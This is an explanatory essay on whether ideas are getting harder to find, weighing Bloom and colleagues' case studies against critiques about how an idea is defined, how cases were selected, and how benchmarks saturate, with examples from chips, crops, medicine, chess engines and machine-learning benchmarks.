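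These weights are a weak guide to machine learning because Douglas and Verstyuk took them from payroll's share of output in the American research-services industry, rather than estimating them from benchmark results. This method assumes that firms pay for labour and capital in proportion to what each contributes. The weights from the 151 computer-vision models describe only two tasks, but they do come from machine learning.

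Benchmark performance also improved faster than Douglas and Verstyuk's model predicts. It doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period. One likely reason is that AI research used a growing share of all computing power, whereas the model assumes a fixed share. They cite the chip designer Nvidia, whose revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

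Their index is useful for checking whether the field kept progressing, but less useful for measuring research productivity. It rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks as well as when they improve results on old ones, so some of its growth reflects the field taking on more problems. The choice of benchmarks also matters in the dissertation, which tracks progress only on selected tests.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

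Besiroglu's claim that duplication outweighs the help from past discoveries requires separate estimates of λ and β. These are hard to obtain when effort and technology both rise steadily.

In the earlier example, a field's effort grows by 7% a year and its technology improves by 35% a year. The values λ = 1 and β = 0.2 fit this history perfectly. Each year, extra researchers raise the growth rate by 7% of its level, and greater difficulty lowers it by 0.2 × 35%, which is also 7%. But λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 fit just as well, because both effects are then 3.5%. Any pair with the same ratio gives the same history, and more years of steady growth would not help to choose between them.

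The choice of λ matters once effort departs from its trend. If the field doubled its staff overnight, annual progress would rise from 35% to 70% with λ = 1, but only to about 49% with λ = 0.5. If it froze hiring instead, progress would slow after ten years to 21% a year with λ = 1 and 26% with λ = 0.5. When duplication is strong (a low λ), changes in hiring affect progress less. To estimate the two exponents, an analyst needs a period in which effort surged or stalled.

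Erdil and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how much a steady trend reduces the information in a data set. If the logarithms of effort and technology have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for American TFP from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so the 67 annual observations amount to only about three effective ones.

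Their best fit to those data gives λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, so neither exponent is known with any precision. The ratio of the two, r, is much better determined. When they allow only positive values of λ, r is about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, close to the figure Bloom and colleagues report.

The data could not rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity. Erdil and colleagues accept that the finding of a large β is reliable for anyone who already believes that research effort matters and that Bloom and colleagues measured it correctly. But they argue that the reasons for those beliefs must come from outside the dataset.

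The same problem affects machine learning. A tenfold rise in authors with no visible speed-up could reflect a strong duplication effect, or it could mean that author counts are a poor measure of the effort behind new records. In the second case, a low estimate of λ would result from mismeasured effort rather than duplicated work.

In principle, a large set of benchmarks can help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of effort. If some tests are new and others are nearly solved in the same year, difficulty varies while the sub-field's effort does not. But this works only if the same equation holds for all the tests. All computer vision benchmarks also share one history of how many people worked in the field, so adding more of them doesn't add data on effort. Besiroglu's evidence that productivity per author fell is therefore stronger than his evidence for why it fell.

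### Computer chess

Computer chess is unusual in having detailed records of both effort and progress. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers keep improving. They publish its Elo rating, the standard measure for comparing chess players, and count the tests they run on proposed changes.

Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into software efficiency, or how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. About 100 Elo points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They had 255 observations of progress from 2013 onwards, and effort rose and fell enough for them to separate it from the general trend.

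The estimated λ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and the estimated β is 0.48 (standard error 0.07). At these values, doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by only about 31%, and a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the progress from a given amount of testing by two thirds. As in Besiroglu's dissertation, λ is far below 1 and β is between 0 and 1. In chess, however, the unit of effort is a test run on a computer, so a low λ may partly mean that extra tests go to less promising changes.

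The ratio of the two exponents gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut of dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency (55%) by that of testing (23%) gives an estimate of 2.4, which is almost three times too high if the fitted equation is correct.

The shortcut fails here because it assumes that progress has settled into a steady relation with effort. Under the fitted equation, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain progress of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster, so its progress should slow even if testing keeps growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips comes from a similar comparison of trends, but the shortcut is safer for chips because of their steady exponential growth over more than four decades.

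The chess result has its own weaknesses. Effort has a statistically significant influence on progress (p = 0.004), but including it improves prediction only slightly. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80% of the observations, the remaining 20% were about 16 times more probable with effort in the equation than without it, which is modest support for a model with an extra parameter. They also had to split the data after 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network for judging positions and its efficiency jumped. Neither version of the model could have predicted a jump in the later data if the earlier data had not contained this one.

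Cause and effect may also run in both directions, because volunteers may run more tests when they see a promising idea. Correcting for this requires a factor that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing, and Erdil and colleagues found none. The true effect of effort on progress could therefore be larger or smaller than their estimate.

### Other kinds of software

The evidence is thinner for other software. Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Outside machine learning, they estimated it for SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and for linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources under simple constraints. They measured effort in all four fields by the number of different authors listed in OpenAlex, a catalogue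 of research papers.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

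The growth rates for authors follow from the reported doubling times and the shortcut estimates of r, assuming continuous compounding. If efficiency improved steadily, research productivity fell at the same rate as the number of authors grew. It would then have halved about every 13 months in computer vision and every eight to ten years in SAT solvers and linear programming.

A halving every 13 months is much faster than the steepest decline in Besiroglu's dissertation. The two calculations use different measures of progress, and the later one counts only authors who wrote about both computer vision and deep learning. That group was still new in 2012, so the count rises steeply. The rapid decline is also weak evidence about returns to effort, because the central estimate of r is higher for computer vision than for linear programming, where productivity fell far more slowly.

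Each estimate of r uses a single figure for the average rate of progress over the period. That is too little data to fit the equation directly, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was about 0.03 to 37.5. The single observation narrowed this range considerably, but in every field except SAT solvers, the resulting range still includes values above and below 1, where technology doubles once for each doubling of effort.

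The separate exponents remain almost unknown. For computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so doubling the number of researchers could multiply the rate of progress by anything from about 1.2 to 64. These data therefore cannot confirm or refute the strong duplication effect that Besiroglu found in the same field.

These wide ranges still understate the uncertainty because they exclude errors in the progress and effort figures. The progress figure for SAT solvers is especially rough. It combines another study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The effort figures depend on which OpenAlex subject labels define a field. A broader or narrower set would give a different r, and we can't test which set is right with only one observation of progress per field.

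## The objection that the decline comes from the definition of an idea

The case studies infer the number of ideas from results such as transistor counts and crop yields, because nobody can count ideas directly. An analyst therefore has to decide how large a result one idea produces. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue that the finding of falling research productivity comes from this decision more than from the data, and that the studies overcount the research behind each gain.

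### Transistors counted two ways

Suppose each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. Transistor counts grew at the same annual rate in 2014 as in 1971, so the number of ideas per year was also the same. Research effort had risen 18-fold, so the number of ideas per researcher fell by a factor of 18.

Now suppose each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips gained 1,155,546 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing by the same rise in effort gives

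1,155,546 ÷ 18 ≈ 64,197

so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

An absolute gain is a percentage gain multiplied by the level already reached. When a series grows at a steady percentage, measuring ideas as absolute gains instead of percentage gains therefore raises the growth in research productivity by the same factor as the growth in the level. For chips, the level rose about a million-fold, far more than any plausible rise in research effort. The objection is much stronger for chips than for crops, whose yields only about doubled.

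The transistor record doesn't show which description is right, because a steady flow of ideas that each raise the transistor count by 1% can produce the same curve as a growing flow of ideas that each add a thousand transistors.

The economist Brad DeLong had made a similar point about the working paper, which put the rise in research effort at 25-fold. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which multiply density by 2^25, or more than 32 million. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. On his figures, each researcher in the later doubling adds over a million times as much density as one in the first. His count is slightly too high, since doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives 21 or 22 doublings, but his argument also works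 with the lower count.

DeLong, who also wrote the later comment for Equitable Growth, objects to treating exponential growth as the default just because exponential models are easy to write down.

Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They define an idea so that a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth, and they write that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Guzey and colleagues object that readers outside economics would not know about this definition. They cite an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in which Bloom and his three co-authors wrote that "unique, original, and untapped ideas" were becoming more expensive to find, without explaining their definition.

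That criticism is fair. The 18-fold figure measures how much more research it takes to double a transistor count, and doesn't show that engineers have good ideas less often.

### Why economists count percentages

What's New Under the Sun illustrates the critics' point with recipes. Suppose a team of cooks invents one recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% a year when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, even though inventing a recipe has not become harder.

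The growth models that the case studies test already assume something similar. In these models, a fixed quantity of research resources produces a fixed number of innovations. Resources include equipment, computers and libraries as well as people, and they improve as the economy grows. A hundred researchers today therefore have more resources than a hundred researchers did in 1970.

A constant number of effective researchers can produce constant percentage growth even if each innovation adds a fixed amount to technology. Suppose that R units of resources add a × R to technology each year, where a is a constant, and that the resources behind each effective researcher grow in proportion to the level of technology, A. Then S effective researchers use S × A units of resources and add a × S × A to technology each year. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of a × S, which is constant when S is constant.

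The argument works better for a whole economy than for chips. Wages and research tools may improve in step with the economy's general level of technology, but the resources behind each chip researcher did not grow a million-fold along with transistor counts. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, there is little reason to expect constant percentage growth from a constant team. The 2020 study tested a model that predicts such growth within each product line, and the percentage measure is still the right one for that purpose.

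What's New Under the Sun also gives a practical reason to ask how much effort each gain takes. People expect progress to continue at the rate they are used to, such as computers that double in speed every few years or crops that yield a couple more bushels each year. The evidence indicates that keeping up these rates takes more and more research. The examples mix percentages with absolute amounts, but that is acceptable if the question is how much effort it takes to continue each field's past progress. Guzey and colleagues call this a reasonable question to study, as long as researchers say they are asking it.

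### Different scales for medicine and crops

Guzey and colleagues object that the 2020 study defines an idea differently in different fields. It counts percentage gains for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. But the yields of all four crops also rose in roughly a straight line, and the study gives no reason for treating them differently.

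The choice of scale can reverse a result, as the critics show with invented numbers for wheat. Yields start at 100 bushels per acre in 1970, and their annual growth rate falls gradually from 3% to 2% by 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. Research productivity falls by a third in percentage terms. But it rises by 80% in bushels, because 2% of the much higher 2010 yield is 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 at the start.

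In the real crop data, switching to bushels does not have this effect. Straight-line growth means yields rise by the same number of bushels every year, so if research effort increases, the bushels gained per researcher must fall by the same factor.

Bloom and colleagues argue in their response, which Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix, that linear growth strengthens their case, because if it takes exponentially growing research to produce even linear progress, exponential progress must be getting harder to achieve. This is a good answer for crops, but it does not address the complaint about chips, where progress was exponential.

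Medical research productivity would also have declined if output had been measured in percentages. By the critics' calculation, output rose 2.2-fold while the number of researchers rose 4.2-fold, so productivity fell 1.9-fold. They get a 1.2-fold rise in productivity between 1975 and 2006 by assuming that life expectancy is the natural logarithm of the number of ideas. They consider this assumption more reasonable because the risk of death climbs steeply with age, which should make each further year of life harder to add.

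If life expectancy is the natural logarithm of the number of ideas, each additional year requires multiplying the total stock of ideas by about 2.7. Under this definition, researchers find more ideas than before, but each idea extends life by less. The difficulty is then in turning ideas into longer lives rather than in finding them, but an extra year of life still takes as much research as in the original calculation.

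Guzey and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that the method can produce the decline. If an analyst chooses whichever scale makes past progress look steady, output per year is constant by construction, so measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever the pace of progress.

The objection is logically sound, but it only partly describes the case studies. Measured medical output more than doubled by the critics' own figure, and years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s. The percentage growth of corn yields also changed. The objection applies most directly to chips, where output is a constant 35% a year and the decline comes entirely from the rising number of researchers.

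The critics found another inconsistency in the study's code. For cancer, the study uses the death rate among people who have the disease, but for heart disease it uses the death rate in the whole population. A treatment that prevents heart disease therefore counts as progress, while one that prevents cancer does not.

According to a comment in the code, deaths from breast cancer had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because people who would once have died of something else were living long enough to develop it. For heart disease, much of the improvement came from fewer people falling ill. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the authors chose whichever measure gave the neater result. Both choices have a medical rationale, and neither clearly favours a finding of decline, but using different measures makes it unsafe to compare the size of the decline between the two diseases.

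### Straight-line growth in whole economies

The choice between absolute and percentage gains also affects how economists interpret national productivity. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that TFP rises by a fixed amount each year. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it increases by about 0.0245 a year. That is 2.45% growth at first, but only 1.2% after 40 years, when TFP has roughly doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this account, the apparent slowdown in American productivity growth comes from expecting a constant percentage increase.

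Philippon illustrates the difference with two imaginary forecasters who in 1983 know the history of TFP since 1947. One expects TFP to grow by a constant percentage each year, and the other expects it to grow by a constant amount. Both models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but the second forecast comes much closer to actual TFP by 2019.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the idea more formally. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the 2020 study.) They start with a 90% weight on exponential growth and update it by how well each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead. By the end of the American data in 2022, nearly all the weight is on straight-line growth. The straight-line model's average squared forecasting error is less than half that of the exponential model, and it forecasts better in 22 of the 23 countries they study.

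According to a critique of the 2022 paper, cited by a commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponential growth fits longer records better, and the recent success of the straight line is mostly due to assumptions about random errors. The later comparison of squared errors depends less on such assumptions, so it partly answers this objection. But Philippon also finds that the yearly increments became larger around 1830 and again around 1930. The record therefore curves upwards over several centuries, and the straight line describes only the periods between these breaks.

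Even if TFP grows by the same absolute amount each year, research productivity has fallen. In the figures that Guzey and colleagues take from the 2020 study, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Under constant annual TFP gains, the absolute gain per effective researcher therefore fell to 1/23 of its earlier level.

If there is no duplication effect (λ = 1), a growing number of researchers can produce constant increments only if β is above 1 in the idea production function. Past discoveries would then make even absolute gains harder to achieve. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. They also warn that formal research budgets cover only a fraction of innovative activity, so effort may have risen by less or more than measured.

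Guzey and colleagues noticed before Philippon did that American TFP grew in a straight line, and he cites them for it. But they reject TFP as a measure of innovation, so they use the observation only to show that the 2020 study treats similar series differently.

### Points, halvings and answers per mistake

Benchmarks allow even more choice than transistor counts. Suppose a team of constant size raises a program's accuracy from 90% to 95% in one year and to 97.5% in the next. The program first makes one mistake in every 10 answers, then one in 20, then one in 40.

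| Measure of progress | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 points | 2.5 points | halves |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1 | 1 | stays constant |
| Answers per mistake | 10 | 20 | doubles |

The log-odds scale that Erdil and Sevilla used to study benchmark records gives nearly equal gains of 0.75 and 0.72, which is close to the result of counting halvings.

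The best scale depends on what people want from the program. If someone has to correct each wrong photo label by hand, the first year's work saves 50 corrections per thousand photos and the second year's saves 25. If someone needs 20 correct answers in a row, the two years' improvements are about equal, because the chance of success rises from 12% to 36% and then to 60%, assuming that mistakes are independent.

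The choice of definition could also overturn a finding like Besiroglu's, in which the number of computer-vision researchers rose tenfold without any visible speed-up in progress. Suppose the error rate on a hypothetical benchmark keeps halving at the same pace, falling from 30% to 3% while research effort rises tenfold. Progress is steady if each halving counts equally, so research productivity falls tenfold. But the yearly gain in answers per mistake rises tenfold along with effort, so productivity is constant by that measure.

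Machine learning is therefore closer to chips than to corn. Its measured decline depends on treating each halving of the error rate, or some similar proportional gain, as the same amount of progress. Many people would accept that convention because it gives credit for improvements near the top of the scale, but a reader who measures progress by answers per mistake could see no decline in the same scores.

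### From an 18-fold rise to a halving

Besides changing the scale, critics can argue that researchers may have spent more of their time on goals that the case studies do not measure, or may have become less able on average. Guzey and colleagues make four adjustments of this kind to the chip figure, which together change an 18-fold rise in the research needed for each doubling of transistor counts into a fall by half.

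| Adjustment | Rise in research per doubling afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | company research budgets |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold | patent data |
| Leave out semiconductor research unrelated to transistor density | 4-fold | supposition |
| Allow for less talented researchers | no change since 1971 | data on gifted students, plus a supposed fall in talent |
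| Allow for older and slower companies | fall by half | supposition |

The reduction from 18-fold to 8-fold is well supported. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors, for example. Bloom and colleagues also publish the 8-fold figure themselves, as their narrow estimate.

The critics get from 8-fold to 4-fold by supposing that companies now work on twice as many uses of semiconductors as in 1971, so that only half of the remaining research concerns processors. An adjustment in this direction is plausible. An employee of two large chip companies told the critics that engineers do much of their work on products such as image sensors, power supplies and radio chips, where density matters little. The critics also point out that the study's broad measure counts 102,000 effective researchers in 2014 at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but don't manufacture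 them. However, designers do help to produce chips with more transistors, and nobody has shown that the right adjustment is a factor of two.

A recount by the research blog Nintil avoids part of this problem by including only TSMC and companies that make manufacturing equipment, not chip designers. Their combined research spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing that spending by graduate wages gives an 8-fold rise in effort. Nintil reports about the same result when it adjusts for consumer prices instead, although its inflation figure of 55.5% implies a rise closer to 10-fold. Effort therefore still rises when the count is limited to manufacturing, though some of the increase reflects TSMC's growing share of the industry, since it was still a young company in 1995.

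The adjustment for talent removes the remaining fourfold rise. Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th, because software companies now attract the best people. They cite research on mathematically gifted students, in which the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to earn a patent as those in the top 1% but outside the top 0.75%. They treat this sixfold difference as the effect of a drop of 0.75 percentage points and scale it down to fourfold for a drop of 0.5.

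The student data show a strong link between early ability and later achievement, but they are a poor guide to chip researchers. Many of the less gifted students probably never became engineers, which lowers their chance of earning a patent. Among researchers hired by chip companies, the gap in patenting between the more and less gifted should be smaller. The size of the fall in talent is also a guess.

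Bloom and colleagues say their measure of effort already allows for changes in talent. Less able researchers earn less, so a company that hires more of them does not increase its spending in proportion. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. Guzey and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which ten brilliant researchers leave the chip industry and companies replace them with a thousand ordinary ones, each on a fifth of the pay. Spending on salaries would rise 20-fold, and so would Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort, even though chip research had become no harder.

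Some evidence suggests that researchers' average ability has fallen, though by less than the critics suppose. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) use a model of career choice, fitted to earnings data, to estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to choosing another career are less able than the average researcher. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education.

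If ability fell at an even rate and chip research followed the national pattern, the average chip researcher in 2014 would have been about 60% as able as the average one in 1971. The 18-fold rise would shrink to about 11-fold, and the 8-fold rise to about 5-fold. But Ekerdt and Wu study researchers as a whole, so they do not measure whether chip companies lost talent to software companies. Guzey and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of such a loss, such as starting salaries of $187,000 for software engineers at Google and $102,000 at Intel.

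The final adjustment supposes that ageing companies have become so bureaucratic that each improvement takes twice as many researchers. If so, bureaucracy explains part of the decline in research productivity but does not make the decline smaller, because companies still need twice as many people for the same gain. This explanation would weaken the conclusion that discoveries themselves have become harder, since better management could reverse that part of the decline.

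Some crop research may have gone into preventing yields from falling, because weeds and pests evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use. If each new herbicide works for ten years and researchers invent one every ten years, they are as productive as ever, but yields don't rise. Guzey and colleagues argue that a growing burden of this kind could cancel out advances in seeds and crop protection. Each further gain in yield would then really take more research, but counting only the gain would understate what the researchers achieved.

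A calculation in What's New Under the Sun limits how much of the decline such arguments can explain. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of corn research aimed at yield must have fallen by at least 83%, and the share of chip research aimed at transistor counts by about 95%. For chips, the patent data support a fall of only a little over half, which accounts for the difference between the 18-fold and 8-fold estimates.

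In their response, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005. Guzey and colleagues also say it is extremely unlikely that the research needed to double transistor counts stayed constant, and they describe their four adjustments as a hypothetical exercise.

The two sides therefore agree that each doubling came to need more research, but disagree about how much more and what to call it. After the adjustments that are based on data, the research needed per doubling still rose roughly 5- to 11-fold, although better evidence on chip researchers' talent and goals could lower this estimate.

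## The objection that the cases were cherry-picked

A handful of fields may not represent research in general, even if the figures for each are accurate. Authors may pick cases because they show a decline. They may also pick honestly from a biased pool, since long records exist mostly for old and famous fields. Or declines within fields may not mean that research overall is declining, because researchers keep leaving exhausted fields for new ones.

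### How Bloom and colleagues chose their cases

Bloom and colleagues included a case only if they could get data on both its output and the research effort behind it. The fields they considered but dropped include the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the efficiency of solar panels, the price of light and the sequencing of the human genome. Progress in these fields was fairly easy to measure, but they could not find a good series for research effort. Bloom mentions another candidate, batteries, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nicholas Bloom on Management, Productivity, and Scientific Progress (Ep. 102)* (2020), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, and says they have made slow but steady progress.

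The rule gives some protection against picking cases by their results. Nobody can calculate research productivity without an effort series, so the authors can't have left out solar panels because they found it was rising there. But they had to judge which effort series were good enough, which leaves room for bias. The rule also doesn't cover choices within a case, such as the year a series starts, which makes a large difference for cancer.

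The dropped fields might have supported the pattern or contradicted it. Bloom and colleagues mention the speed of aircraft as a possible example of slow innovation caused by a large β. Genome sequencing could have been an exception, because its cost fell abruptly in the late 2000s when laboratories adopted a new kind of machine. The result for solar panels might depend on whether the measure is the share of sunlight they turn into electricity, which can't exceed 100%, or their price, which can keep halving.

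The published results include exceptions that a biased author could have left out. When Bloom and colleagues allow for duplication (λ = 0.75), research productivity rises in two of their 16 series on chips, crops and medicine. It rises by 1.6% a year for cotton with crop protection included, and by 0.4% a year for all cancers when they measure effort by publications.

Those 16 series cover only nine subjects, most of them in two versions. If half of all fields had no decline, a random draw of nine would include at most one such field only about 2% of the time. But four of the nine are American crops, and breast cancer is also part of the total for all cancers, so the nine are not independent. If chips, crops and medicine count as one draw each, all three would show a decline by chance one time in eight. The case studies are too few to establish how common decline is, even if nobody picked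 them for their results.

Still, selection is unlikely to have produced the decline in research productivity. American research effort has grown so much since the 1930s that a typical field probably gained researchers, and if its rate of progress stayed the same, its research productivity fell. To find no decline, an author would have to choose fields where progress sped up as fast as effort grew, or where effort hardly grew, as in cotton and wheat for long periods.

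### Why long records favour some fields

Requiring data on both output and effort creates its own bias, toward older fields that survived. Governments have collected farm statistics for generations, and publicly traded companies have to report their spending. A ten-year-old field has at most ten years of records, and one that failed early may have none. The chip series, however, covers its industry's early years as well as its maturity, because it starts in 1971, when Intel sold its first commercial processor.

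Choosing famous fields can exaggerate the decline in research productivity. Fields often become famous as many people join them, and a rapid rise in effort can make productivity fall sharply even where returns to effort are good, as happened with chips.

A lucky period can have a similar effect. Suppose progress in a field varies at random around 10% a year, and outsiders start following it after a few years at 15%. Progress will probably drop back towards 10%, which looks like a slowdown of a third even though research has not become harder.

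But choosing cases with long records can also understate the decline in research productivity. Moore's law is famous because chips kept improving at the same pace for over four decades. If another field had stalled after ten years despite heavy hiring, its research productivity would have fallen further than that of chips, but few people would have kept track of it. It is hard to tell which of these biases is larger for technologies in general.

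### Which benchmarks build up a record

In machine learning, it is easier to see what a selection leaves out, because Papers with Code also listed benchmarks that hardly anyone used. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) used the site's data to study 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% had results from at least three different dates, and a study of trends has to leave out most of the others.

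Researchers concentrate on a few popular tests. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The equivalent share was 10% for language datasets across all years and 5% for computer vision datasets.

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets but none of the unpopular ones had their own public ranking of results. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Whether a benchmark builds up a long record may therefore depend on its publicity and who made it, as well as on researchers' progress.

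Even popular benchmarks have incomplete histories of results. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers with Code included about a third of record-setting results. Only 14 of the sampled papers set a record, so the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to just over half. Missing results make improvements look fewer and larger than they were.

Someone could make progress look steady, slowing or accelerating by choosing which benchmarks to cite. Ott and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 1,079 performance curves by shape, leaving out those with fewer than five records or less than a year of data. About 43% of the curves rose fairly steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed nearly flat for a long time before a sudden jump. Cherry-picking is less of a concern with Besiroglu's dissertation because it covers 93 benchmarks, although they are widely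 accepted ones rather than a random sample.

A flat curve of benchmark scores can mean that techniques have stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest, or that scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. If researchers have lost interest, effort has fallen along with progress, so research productivity may not have changed.

Researchers often abandon a benchmark but keep working on the task. Ott and colleagues found that from 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks produced no new records. The number of benchmarks with no further results at all also rose from 2020, although the peak in 2021 partly reflects where the data end. But none of the language tasks stopped producing records altogether after becoming established. Researchers could move to newer tests, such as the second version of VQA, a benchmark for answering questions about pictures.

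### How soon benchmarks saturate

Saturation is also common among benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and late 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met several other conditions, then added some from research papers, for a total of 60. On 29 of the 60, the top five models scored so closely that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them.

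Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the random error expected from a test of that size. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. If the test counts as only 100 questions, the gap is well within random error, and the saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.82. That is above the threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. If all 10,000 questions count, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the index is close to zero.

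The figure of nearly half is therefore rough. When Akhtar and colleagues changed their settings, between 52% and 82% of the benchmarks moved to another of their five saturation levels, usually a neighbouring one. The ranking from most to least saturated changed much less.

Close scores are also not direct evidence of a slowdown, because the index measures how well a benchmark separates models at one time, not how fast they are improving. Five companies could have equally good models that are all improving quickly, or equally poor ones on a test that nobody is close to solving.

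Still, the study suggests that many benchmarks have a short useful life. About 43% of those released in the past two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. How long a benchmark can be used to measure progress also depends partly on its design. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only eight of the benchmarks had private questions.

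### Why following one benchmark builds in a slowdown

Besiroglu corrected for scores that approach 100%, but a benchmark's true ceiling can be lower if its official key contains wrong answers. A study that tracks scores up to that ceiling will still find a slowdown, even if the field is progressing steadily.

Suppose a team of constant size raises a program's log-odds of answering correctly by 1 every year, but the test's answer key is wrong for 4% of questions. If the program never matches those wrong answers by chance, its score can't exceed 96%.

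| Year | True accuracy | Benchmark score | Yearly gain in score, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.2% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.4% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 94.3% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.4% | 0.22 |

The yearly gain falls by about three quarters between the first year and the fifth, although the team stays equally productive. The log-odds scale doesn't help much when the real limit is 96%.

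Counting every researcher in a sub-field can make the error worse. Suppose all 1,000 researchers in a sub-field work on one benchmark. Later the sub-field has 2,000 researchers, but only 200 still work on that benchmark because the rest have moved to harder ones. If each of the 200 contributes as much as before, progress on the old benchmark is a fifth of what it was. An analyst who divides that progress by all 2,000 researchers will conclude that research productivity has fallen tenfold, when it hasn't fallen. An author count for a whole sub-field, like Besiroglu's, is open to this error if many of the authors have left the benchmarks in the study.

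A different selection effect works in the other direction. Benchmarks on which nobody makes progress may have only one or two results, so a study of trends leaves them out, along with the effort researchers spent on them. The remaining benchmarks then overstate what the average project achieved. This affects the measured level of research productivity more than its trend, unless such failures became more or less common over time.

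### When new fields replace old ones

Even a perfect set of case studies might not represent research as a whole. Guzey and colleagues point out that one or two centuries ago, a study like that of Bloom and his co-authors would have had to track mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes. It would have been a poor guide to the future of computing, because nobody knew that transistors would replace all three. Guzey and colleagues add that new ideas overall could be getting easier to find even as those within each field get harder to find, since researchers can draw on everything earlier fields produced.

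The product-variety models in growth theory contain a related argument. Besides Young, Bloom and colleagues credit it to Dinopoulos and Thompson, Peretto, and Howitt, who all published their versions in the late 1990s. In these models, each product line improves at a rate of

growth rate = a × S/N

where S is the number of researchers, N is the number of product lines and a is a constant. The rate stays the same as long as S and N grow together. The models differ in detail. In Peretto's, for example, a larger population supports more firms, each of which improves its own product. An article by Laincz and Peretto sums up the argument in its title, which refers to "an error of aggregation not specification".

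The declines in the case studies count against these models, but new fields could still keep up the productivity of research as a whole.

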